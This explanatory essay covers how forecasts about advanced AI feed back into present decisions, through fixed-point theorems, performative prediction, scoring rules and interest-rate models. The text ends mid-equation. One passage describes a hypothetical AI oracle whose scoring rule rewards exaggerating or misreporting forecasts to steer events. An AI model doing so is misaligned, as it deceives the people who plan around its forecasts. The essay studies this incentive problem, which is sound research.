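# How expectations about advanced AI feed back into present decisions, in forecasts and scenarios

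## How expectations about the future act on the present

People already make decisions based on forecasts and scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies order chips, laboratories choose research projects and governments draft laws partly because of what they expect AI systems to do in several years. Some of these decisions affect how quickly or safely AI develops, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Social scientists often call this reflexivity.

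A forecast can affect the event it predicts by changing what its readers do. Someone who takes the forecast seriously may make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice may make the event more or less likely, or change its date. Suppose a research group announces an even chance of human-level AI by 2035, and the head of a cloud company reads this and orders twice as many chips as planned. If the extra chips speed up AI research, the forecast has helped human-level AI arrive earlier.

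A forecast about advanced AI can fail to affect the future at any step. The head of a company may never see it, or may distrust the people who made it. She may believe it and still change nothing, because she has no money for more chips or would have bought them anyway. Or she may buy more chips because of the forecast without changing when advanced AI arrives, for instance if a shortage of electricity is limiting the research. Evidence that a forecast changed a decision is therefore not enough to show that it changed the future.

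Present decisions depend on what people now believe about the future, because later events cannot cause earlier ones. Suppose a firm buys land in 2026 because its managers expect human-level AI, which then arrives in 2035. The managers' belief caused the purchase, and would have done so even if it had been wrong.

### Forecasts, scenarios and timelines

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen. A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, with or without a probability. A scenario can change decisions even if nobody thinks it likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, makes a comparison with defence planning. Military planners prepare for a contingency if it is plausible and serious enough, without waiting to agree on its probability,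 and the review recommends using AI forecasts in the same way. "Believing" a forecast, in the chain above, can therefore mean only thinking it plausible enough to prepare for.

People who work on AI use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when some milestone will arrive or, strictly, a probability distribution over dates. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other definitions give very different dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A reader who confuses the two milestones could conclude from the first date that the matter is urgent, or from the second that it can wait for the next generation.

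### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and holds much of its money in liquid form. Then a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and some of them queue up to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so each withdrawal leaves less for those still waiting. More people join the queue when they see it, and within two days the bank really cannot pay its depositors.

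Merton observed that a public prediction about a bank becomes part of the bank's situation, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet have no influence on its orbit. By his definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must begin as a false belief and lead to behaviour that makes it true. He was particularly worried that those who spread the rumour would then point to the failed bank as proof that they had been right all along.

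*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) argues that a belief fulfilled itself only if a different belief would have led to a different result. Biggs gives the example of a teacher who thinks a pupil very able and so provides better lessons and more encouragement, and the pupil does well. If the pupil would have done just as well under a teacher who expected little, the teacher had simply noticed existing talent. The two cases look the same from the outside, but researchers can separate them by experiment. They tell teachers that certain pupils, whom they have picked at random, have unusual potential, and they compare those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Nobody can run such an experiment on the beliefs of the whole AI industry, so claims about the effect of a real AI forecast usually have to rest on weaker comparisons.

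Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first, which is hard to apply to probabilistic forecasts because a 30 percent forecast is neither true nor false when it is announced. Biggs relaxes this to "false or arbitrary", but also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand their part in the result. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, because every driver knows they do it only because others do. By the same standard, an industry that knowingly works towards a shared projection, as chip makers did with Moore's law, might not qualify either. A looser definition is more useful for AI, in which a forecast is "performative" if publishing it makes the event more likely (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-defeating).

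Merton mentioned self-defeating prophecies only in a footnote, where he called them "suicidal". Suppose a motoring service predicts a two-hour jam on the coast road for Friday afternoon. Many drivers leave early or take the train, and the road is almost empty. The forecast was wrong, but it would have been correct if the service had not published it. Whether the service could have announced a shorter delay that was still correct after drivers reacted is a fixed-point problem. As with the bank, the outcome is a poor guide to how good the forecast was. Judged by outcomes alone, the motoring service looks incompetent and the people who spread the rumour about the bank look well informed.

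Some forecasts fulfil themselves for a while and then fail. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston after the First World War a return of 50 percent in 45 days, supposedly by trading postal reply coupons between countries. Ponzi never attempted the trade and instead paid earlier investors with money from later ones. These payments convinced more people to invest, and the promised returns kept arriving until the scheme collapsed. The case is unusually clear because there was no real business, so belief alone must have produced the returns. It is much harder to tell how much of a boom comes from belief when the asset has a use, as a data centre does.

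### Anticipating and reacting

All these cases involve feedback from expectations, in which people change a present choice because of what they expect to happen. The more familiar kind of learning is feedback from outcomes, in which people change a choice because of what they have already observed. A thermostat uses feedback from outcomes, since it switches the heating on only after the room has cooled below a set temperature. A householder who hears that a frost is coming and lights the boiler in the afternoon, while the house is still warm, is acting on an expectation, which the thermostat cannot do.

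The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen built a general theory around this difference. *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012), written in 1979, defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a model of itself or its surroundings and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. Rosen knew that scientists distrusted the idea because, taken literally, a system whose present behaviour depends on future circumstances breaks the rule that causes come before their effects. But the model exists in the present and can affect present behaviour, so *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* (Louie, 2010) concludes that such systems do not violate causality. In a lecture, *On Information and Complexity*, Rosen (1985) went further. He connected anticipation with Aristotle's "final cause", the purpose for which a thing happens, and argued that only systems too complex for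 the Newtonian style of description can have one. Explaining how people respond to forecasts does not require this stronger claim, since nobody doubts that people can imagine the future and act on what they imagine.

Plants prepare for a coming season by responding to present cues. In a preface to the second edition of Rosen's book, his daughter Judith Rosen describes perennials from warm climates that gardeners in western New York grow as annuals. Native plants start to go dormant in August, on cues such as the shortening days, but the imported ones have no inherited information about such winters and keep flowering until the first freeze kills them. Growers get poinsettias to bloom in time for Christmas by imitating the right day length or temperature. Judith Rosen writes that the future is as powerful a cause of behaviour as the past, but her examples count against reading that literally,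 since the coming frost has no effect on the imported plants before it arrives and poinsettias bloom even when the cues are artificial.

The examples also show a weakness of acting on expectations, which is that only observation can reveal when the world has diverged from the model. Rosen therefore presented his approach as extending the study of reacting systems, not replacing it. For AGI, this check is largely missing. Sarma and colleagues pointed out in early 2026 that AGI is a one-time event, so there were no resolved forecasts of it to score forecasters on. Decision-makers can still observe intermediate results, and the review advises them to decide in advance which of these should trigger a reassessment.

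### A worked example: the size of a data centre

Expectations matter most when decisions take a long time to have an effect. Suppose demand for computing is 100 units and doubles every year, and a data centre takes two years to build. A firm that builds for current demand opens with 100 units when its customers want 400. If it does the same a year later, it orders enough to bring its total to 200 units, but demand reaches 800 by the time they are ready, so the shortfall grows from 300 units to 600. As long as demand keeps doubling and the firm keeps building this way, it will open each year with a quarter of what its customers want.

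A second firm builds for the forecast and orders 400 units, which meets demand exactly if the doubling continues. If growth stops after one year, demand stays at 200, and the firm has 200 units too many. By the time its managers can see that growth has stopped, the building is half finished.

| | Demand in year 2 | Firm that builds for today's demand | Firm that builds for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
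| Demand doubles in both years | 400 | 100 units, 300 short | 400 units, exactly enough |
| Growth stops after one year | 200 | 100 units, 100 short | 400 units, 200 too many |

The first firm is wrong in both rows, though in the second row it catches up a year later, when its next 100 units arrive. The second firm is wrong in only one row, but in that row it has paid for 200 units that nobody wants. The better choice depends on how likely each row is and how much an idle unit costs compared with turning away a customer.

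So far the forecast has changed only what one firm builds, and demand reaches 400 or stops at 200 whatever that firm decides. If many firms act on the same forecast, the forecast can become self-fulfilling. The added capacity lowers the price of computing, AI developers use the cheaper computing to train larger models and serve more customers, and demand reaches 400 partly because the firms built for 400. The forecast could also be self-defeating, if the rush to build raises the price of chips and electricity so much that customers cut back and growth stalls. The firm places the same order in all three cases, so the order shows that its managers believed the forecast but not how the forecast affected demand.

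### AI forecasts as part of AI development

Forecasts might affect AI through three kinds of choice: investment (which includes data centres), research and policy. These match the users Sarma and colleagues have in mind: investors who allocate capital, laboratory leaders who plan research and officials who set national policy. An investor who expects AGI soon may pay for more computing, a laboratory may move staff to safety work or to automating its own research, and a government may bring a law forward. People who agree on the forecast can still choose differently. The review's example is a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation in different ways. To know what their own decision would change, both need a conditional forecast, which gives the likelihood of the event if somebody takes a specified action. A probability without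 such a condition is not much use for this.

The review argues that AGI forecasts are inputs to a complex system that responds to expectations, "not neutral observations of an external reality". Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, which may speed up development. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may slow it down. But the effect of regulation is less clear, because a government that expects AGI soon could just as well restrict AI as promote it. The review does acknowledge that forecasts may provoke regulatory responses with unintended effects. It adds that a shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation, but warns that forecasters and AI laboratories move in the same social circles and have similar incentives, so their errors may all lean the same way.

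The review supports this argument with one historical case, Moore's law, and does not measure the effect of any AGI forecast. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the draft, which human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised. The researchers report that they had to remove wrong or non-existent citations and outdated claims. At least one inconsistency remains, because a summary defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform humans at every task, while the body of the text defines it as systems that do most jobs as well as a typical person. Anyone taking dates from the review would need to check which definition applies, but the argument about expectations does not depend on either.

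## When a published forecast can still come true

When the motoring service predicted a two-hour jam, drivers avoided the road and the forecast proved wrong. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that every public forecast of the economy has the same problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument in *Performative Prediction*. If a forecast carries authority and reaches many people, they act on it, and their actions change the economy it was meant to predict. Morgenstern thought that better statistics could not solve this. He contrasted economic forecasts with forecasts of natural events, which do not affect what they predict, as Merton later did with Halley's comet.

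He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. If both men believe a prediction of where Holmes will get off, Holmes has a reason to get off somewhere else.

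### The 1954 theorem

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying election forecasts, replied that a forecaster can in principle account for the audience's reaction. In their argument, a response function R gives the real probability R(p) of an event after someone publishes the probability p. The forecast is still correct after publication if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of R. They showed that a fixed point exists if R is continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in the published probability never makes the real one jump.

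To prove that a fixed point exists for a single probability, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the real probability exceeds the published one. Since R(0) and R(1) are probabilities, g(0) = R(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 is at most 0. If g equals 0 at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since R is continuous, g is too, so by the intermediate value theorem it must pass through 0 at some p between 0 and 1, where R(p) = p.

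The same argument can be drawn as a square, with the published probability along the bottom, the real probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the more general tool used in the 1954 papers, gives the same result for forecasts made up of several numbers, such as a timeline that gives a probability for each year.

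### Five possible responses to an AI forecast

A hypothetical, respected institute publishes a probability p that AI systems will be able to run a research laboratory without human help by the end of 2032. It then watches how companies and governments react, works out the new probability and publishes that instead. The table shows the successive forecasts under five invented response functions, starting from 0.8.

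| Response function | Fixed points | Successive published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.425 |
| R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.50, 0.35, 0.425 |
| R(p) = 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 |
| R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.2 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.6 | none | 0.80, 0.20, 0.60, 0.20, 0.60 |

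With R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because it attracts investment. Every 10 points the institute adds to its forecast raise the real probability by 5 points. The first forecast of 0.8 is 0.4 above the fixed point, and each revision halves the remaining distance.

With R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the forecast is partly self-defeating, perhaps because high forecasts frighten governments into slowing the research. If the institute publishes 0.8, the real probability falls to 0.2. If it then publishes 0.2, governments relax and the probability rises to 0.5. Each forecast is still half as far from the fixed point of 0.4 as the one before, but the forecasts now alternate between above and below it. A forecast of 0.4 is correct under either function, so a correct forecast does not show whether publishing a higher number would make the milestone more or less likely.

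With R(p) = 1 − p, the swings never shrink. The correct forecast is 0.5, but the institute reaches it only by publishing exactly that number. Whether revision succeeds depends on the slope of R near the fixed point, because each revision multiplies a small error by roughly that slope. The error shrinks toward zero if the slope is between −1 and 1, which makes the fixed point stable, and grows if the slope is steeper in either direction.

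The function R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ might describe companies that invest when they expect others to invest. Its fixed point at 0.5 is unstable because the slope there is 1.5, while those at 0 and 1 are stable because the slope there is 0. An institute that starts at 0.6 then publishes 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. One that starts at 0.4 publishes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. Both end up correct about opposite outcomes, and they differed only in their opening guess. Since that guess determined the outcome, the forecast's later success is no evidence that the institute understood AI.

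In the last row of the table, a government has promised to restrict the largest training runs if the forecast reaches 0.5. The probability is 0.2 with the restrictions and 0.6 without them, so any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high and any forecast below 0.5 is too low. The theorem does not apply because R jumps from 0.6 to 0.2 when the forecast reaches 0.5. The best single number the institute can publish is just under 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.1, although a conditional forecast that gives both probabilities would be correct.

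Suppose the government tightened its rules gradually instead, so that the probability fell in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.2 as the forecast rose from 0.4 to 0.6. R would then be continuous, with a fixed point at about 0.47. But R's slope there is −2, so each revision would double the forecast's distance from the fixed point, and the institute would soon be swinging between 0.2 and 0.6 again.

No real response is strictly continuous, because it comes from a limited number of people making discrete decisions, so the probability moves in jumps. If thousands of investors change their minds at slightly different forecast probabilities, each jump is small, and some forecast will come close to being right. The theorem helps much less when one government or company can decide a large part of the outcome, as might well be true of advanced AI.

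### What the forecaster would have to know

A fixed point can exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 argument must know R, which depends on how far people believe the forecast. Suppose the institute again assumes that R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, but readers trust it only half as much as it thinks, so the real response is 0.6 − 0.25p. The correct forecast is now 0.48, but the institute calculates 0.4. If it publishes 0.4, the real probability is 0.5.

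Errors of this kind can prevent a market from reaching equilibrium. Palacio-Vera describes how, in 1964, Rothschild added a public forecast to a standard model of a farm market, in which farmers decide how much to grow based on the price they expect. If the forecast was exactly right, the price swung less and less until it settled, but if the forecast was wrong, it never did. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

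Palacio-Vera's own model makes correct public forecasts look more achievable in some situations. Its "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while its "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after a mistake. If a large enough share of the group are hermits, the system settles down by itself, and a forecaster can publish a correct forecast even without knowing how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, people can make almost any forecast come true by believing it, so the forecaster mainly needs credibility.

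The AI industry probably has both trackers and hermits. A laboratory that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker. A firm that cancels a chip order because it expects other firms' orders to cause a glut is a hermit. But hermits stabilise the model by being wrong and trying again, which is possible with Friday traffic but much harder with an event that happens once.

### Models that change their own data

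Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The paper gives the example of a bank that trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to those the model rates as risky, and the higher interest makes some of them default. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. The paper instead uses a distribution map, which became the field's main idea. The map D assigns to each model, with parameters θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that would appear if people used that model. It plays the same role as the response function R, but for a model that makes predictions about many people instead of one published number.

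When using a model changes the data it predicts, the model can be good in two senses. A stable model is the best available for the data that appear when people use it, so retraining on those data would return the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected error on the data that its own use produces.

One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the real probability R(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 0.75, the fixed point at which the forecast equals the resulting probability. If error is measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the expected error of this forecast is 0.1875. The expected error is lowest, about 0.183, for a forecast of 0.833. The publisher should not believe that forecast,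 because the real probability is then only 0.767. It still has a lower expected error because publishing it raises the probability of the event, and events closer to certainty are easier to predict.

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the error. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For a single probability and squared error, β equals γ and ε is the steepest slope of R, so retraining is sure to converge if R is never as steep as 1 in either direction. Otherwise it may never settle.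 In the paper's simplest counterexample, which works like the government's threshold, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) give an example in which the only stable model, θ = 0, can be the worst one available. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², so θ = 0 has the lowest risk when ε is below γ/(2β) and the highest when ε is above it. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore reliably converges to the worst model. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data that appear under it never count against it, and data about the alternatives never appear.

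*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, uses medical examples throughout to show how a prediction can help cause or prevent the outcome it forecasts. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model gives a high probability of death, and the patient then dies. Hospitals may give patients extra care because a model predicts they will return soon after discharge, and those patients stay well. If a hospital retrained both models on its records without noting who received which care, the model that predicts deaths would stay the same, but the model that predicts returns would give lower risk scores to the patients whom the extra care had helped. The hospital might then stop giving them that care.

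Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say performative risk can be reduced either by learning, which means fitting the current data better, or by steering, which means changing the data to make them easier to predict. A video platform learns when it finds out what its users like, and steers when it leads them towards what suits the platform. An AI company that has published a date for its next model has the same choice. It can estimate its rate of progress more carefully, or it can move engineers from other projects to meet the date.

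### Calibration without accuracy

The 1954 theorem requires R to be continuous, and a forecaster must know R to use it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who gets many attempts needs neither condition if her aim is calibration. She is calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives.

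One method that achieves this works in rounds. In each round the forecaster adds up her past errors, giving more weight to those she made with similar forecasts, and looks for a number at which the weighted errors cancel out. She publishes 1 if her forecasts near 1 have on balance been too low, and 0 if those near 0 have been too high. Otherwise the sum is positive at one end and negative at the other, so by the intermediate value theorem it is 0 somewhere in between, and she publishes that number. The theorem here requires continuity only in how she weights her errors, which she chooses, so the public can respond abruptly. After enough rounds she uses one of her past forecasting rules, drawn at random. The remaining miscalibration shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

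The random draw helps in cases like the government with the threshold, just as a coin toss would let Holmes get off the train at a stop Moriarty couldn't predict. Over many similar milestones, the institute could publish 0.5 a quarter of the time, which makes the real probability 0.2, and 0.4999 the rest of the time, which leaves it at 0.6. The average forecast would then almost exactly match the share of milestones that happen, which is 0.5 (a quarter of 0.2 plus three quarters of 0.6). But a reader who treated 0.5 and 0.4999 as different forecasts would find both badly wrong. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't cover that reader's test, because it applies only to tests that treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way.

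Perdomo also proved that forecasts of this kind can be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, the real probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. There is no fixed point, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every calibration test he allows. Her forecasts keep the event's probability close to one half, so they are uninformative and her expected squared error is about 1/4, which is practically the worst possible. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have had an expected squared error of only 0.01.

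*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports a 2026 result by Farina and Perdomo for prediction models in general. They showed that many ordinary learning methods reach a randomised kind of stability, no matter how a model's use changes the data, if the learner picks at random among all the models used along the way. The drawback is that people must first put many models into use, and the number grows quickly as the required precision increases.

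### When a scoring rule rewards moving the event

So far the forecaster has only wanted to be right, but forecasting tournaments rank or pay people by a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The standard example is squared error, called the Brier score when used this way. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of the research assumes the forecast has no effect on the event. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, stated this assumption in 1956.

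Without that assumption, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for moving the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies two simple models of this. In the drift model, the real probability starts at q and moves a fraction α of the way towards the published forecast p, so that R(p) = αp + (1 − α)q. The function 0.6 + 0.2p is the case with q = 0.75 and α = 0.2, where the Brier score rewards a forecast of 0.833 over the honest 0.75. The distortion grows quickly with α. At α = 0.4, the forecaster does best by announcing that the event is certain, which raises the real probability to 0.85 and lowers her expected squared error to 0.15, from 0.1875 for the honest forecast.

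Chan proved that under drift, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast the best one unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50 percent likely. With the three common rules Chan tested, forecasters exaggerate in the direction they already lean. Someone who privately gave AGI a 75 percent chance by some date would publish a higher number, and someone who gave it 25 percent would publish a lower one. Anyone comparing the two forecasts would see more disagreement than there really was.

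In the reversion model, confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the polls make her victory look certain. The real probability is a weighted average of q and 0.5. The weight on 0.5 is 4(p − 0.5)², which is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and rises to 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. Forecasters now have an incentive to publish forecasts closer to 0.5. If q is 0.8, a forecaster with a Brier score does best to publish about 0.68, which keeps the real probability at 0.76.

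The reversion model also shows that "honest" can mean two things. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it equals q, the probability before publication. But publishing 0.8 lowers the real probability to 0.69, and the only forecast that is still correct after publication is about 0.73. This is the fixed point, and it is the number readers need if they want to plan around a forecast.

Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat fee, which removes her reason to lie, and to fine her if an audit finds that she misreported her belief. If she were instead paid by a proper scoring rule and still audited, larger fines would push her towards honesty but never quite make it her best choice, because a very small lie adds almost nothing to her expected fine and still lets her influence the event. Chan concedes that an auditor may be unable to tell an honest forecast from a plausible dishonest one, and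 that it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, and they allow R to have any shape. Their concern was a proposed safe design for AI, an "oracle" that only answers questions and makes forecasts. An oracle can't act, but it can still influence the world through what its readers do. They proved that if R is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point (leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1). As with the forecast of 0.833, this is because a small misstatement at a fixed point barely reduces accuracy, while a small push towards certainty raises the expected score by more.

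When there are several fixed points, the scoring rule also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some over others. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. If the AI had to choose among the three, its Brier score would lead it to avoid 0.6 but give it no reason to prefer 0.1, where the bank probably survives, to 0.9, where the bank probably fails.

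A specially designed scoring rule can fix part of this. For questions with two outcomes and a known limit on how steep R is, they constructed rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to being correct. These rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents for precision near one half. They also proved that no proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes, so none can do it for a timeline that gives a probability for each year. In their simulations with five outcomes and 948 random response functions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real distribution was 0.10.

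Another solution is to stop the forecaster from profiting by her influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem disappears if she chooses her forecast as though the real probability were fixed, then revises it when the probability has moved. The institute in the table revises its forecast in the same way, and this method converges under similar conditions. Prediction markets come close to the same result if every trader is small, because no trader can move the event enough to make a distorted trade worthwhile. But if there are several fixed points, neither method provides a way to choose among them, so the starting point and other accidents determine which one people get.

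### Applying the theory to advanced AI

Nobody knows R for any important AI milestone, or even whether it slopes up or down, since investors and governments may react in opposite ways. Researchers cannot measure R by experiment, as they can the effect of teachers' expectations. They could ask officials and executives how they would respond to various forecast probabilities, but would still have to work out how those responses change the milestone's date.

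R may also change too quickly to measure. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two times produces the same data. Suppose companies build data centres because of a forecast of 0.8, and the institute then lowers the forecast to 0.2. The data centres are still there, so the response to 0.2 is different from what it would have been if the institute had published 0.2 first.

The theory also assumes a single published forecast, but laboratory heads, research institutes, banks and forecasting websites all publish views on AI, often about different milestones. When there are many small forecasters, each has little reason to distort her forecast, as in the prediction market, but their joint influence can still be large. Suppose each of ten forecasters raises the real probability by half a percentage point when she raises her own forecast by ten points. Each could reasonably ignore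 so small an effect. But if all ten raise their forecasts by ten points after reading the same report, the real probability rises by five points, and none of them has allowed for it. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasters share social circles and incentives, which makes such joint shifts a practical concern.

The greatest difficulty is that AGI arrives at most once. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, and Perdomo's method needs many rounds in which the forecaster can be wrong and adjust. If an institute gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2035 and AGI arrives in 2034, nobody can tell from that whether 40 percent was a fixed point or whether the forecast helped. Forecasters can practise on smaller milestones that resolve every few months, such as scores on standard tests of AI systems. But a response function estimated from these milestones may not apply to AGI, since few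 governments would restrict the largest training runs because of a forecast about a test score.

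## Economic and strategic models of acting on expected AI

Nobody can measure the response function for AGI, but economists can model how a household, company or government with clear aims would respond to a forecast it believed. These models differ mainly in how much of the feedback they include. In some, a belief about AI changes only what people do today, while in others it also changes when advanced AI arrives or how dangerous it is.

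### Why expecting AI could raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected transformative AI, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would rise now. They consider "aligned" AI, which does what people want and raises growth in world output above 30 percent a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, because they expect either to be far richer later or to die before they can spend their savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

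To derive the equation, take a household that can lend one dollar today and get back 1 + r dollars next year. Let u′(c) be the benefit of one more dollar of spending to a household that already spends c. This benefit falls as c rises, because a dollar matters less to the rich. The household values next year's benefits at a fraction β of this year's, and there is a probability d that humanity dies out before then. It has no wish to lend more or less when the dollar is worth the same to it in either year:

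u′(c₀) = β(1 − d)(1 + r)u′(c₁)

Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−σ), where σ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. If spending grows at a known rate g, the condition becomes 1 + r = (1 + g)^σ / (β(1 − d)). For small numbers this is roughly

r = ρ + d + σg

where ρ is time preference, the yearly rate at which people discount the future out of impatience.

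With ρ = 1 percent, no extinction risk, σ = 1 and growth of 1.8 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + 0 + 1.8 = 2.8 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent would raise it to 3.8 percent, and so would an extra percentage point of growth, so an observer can't tell from the rate alone whether people are hopeful or afraid. Growth of 30 percent with no extinction risk would raise it to about 31 percent. Large risks require the exact formula. If humanity had an even chance of dying out within a year, a patient household with a steady income would lend only at an interest rate of at least 100 percent, because it would have a 50 percent chance of collecting.

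Because the arrival date is uncertain, an earlier online post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used a timeline adapted from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It gives transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. The post assumes that transformative AI would cause extinction with probability 15 percent and otherwise raise growth to 30 percent. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate would be 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI. With an even chance of transformative AI within about five years, the rate would be 13 percentage points higher than without it. Actual rates were far lower when they wrote, so they concluded that either the timelines were too short or the market was wrong.

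The result hardly depends on whether AI is dangerous. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that the AI is unaligned from 0 to 100 percent, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. After ten years of 30 percent growth, people spend almost 14 times as much, so with σ = 1 an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth of what it was. A 30-year bond is therefore nearly as unattractive to someone who expects this growth as to someone who expects nobody to be alive to collect the payment.

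The simple equation assumes that growth is certain. When growth is uncertain, people also save as a precaution, which lowers the rate. If growth is normally distributed, the reduction is half of σ² times the variance of growth. If AI raised expected growth to 10 percent with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and σ = 1, the rate would be 1 + 10 − 12.5, or −1.5 percent, so expecting AI would lower it.

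Chow and colleagues list other exceptions. Faster growth is no reason to save less if AI brings new goods that keep an extra dollar as valuable as before, or if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours'. Extinction risk is still a reason to save less in both cases. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the related objection that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. Interest rates depend on how much people will want an extra dollar, which a forecast of total output doesn't settle.

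Another objection is that most people may gain nothing from AI. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect investors' preferences weighted by wealth, so interest rates would still rise even if only an elite expected to become rich. But people who expect to lose their wages may also change how much they save, and this can affect interest rates more than growth does.

### Saving to win a share of AI labour

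Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will one day do all human work and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Households that are richer on that day get more of it. If household i owns capital k_i and average capital is K, its share of AI labour is

l_i = (k_i/K)^λ ÷ (the average of (k_j/K)^λ over all households j)

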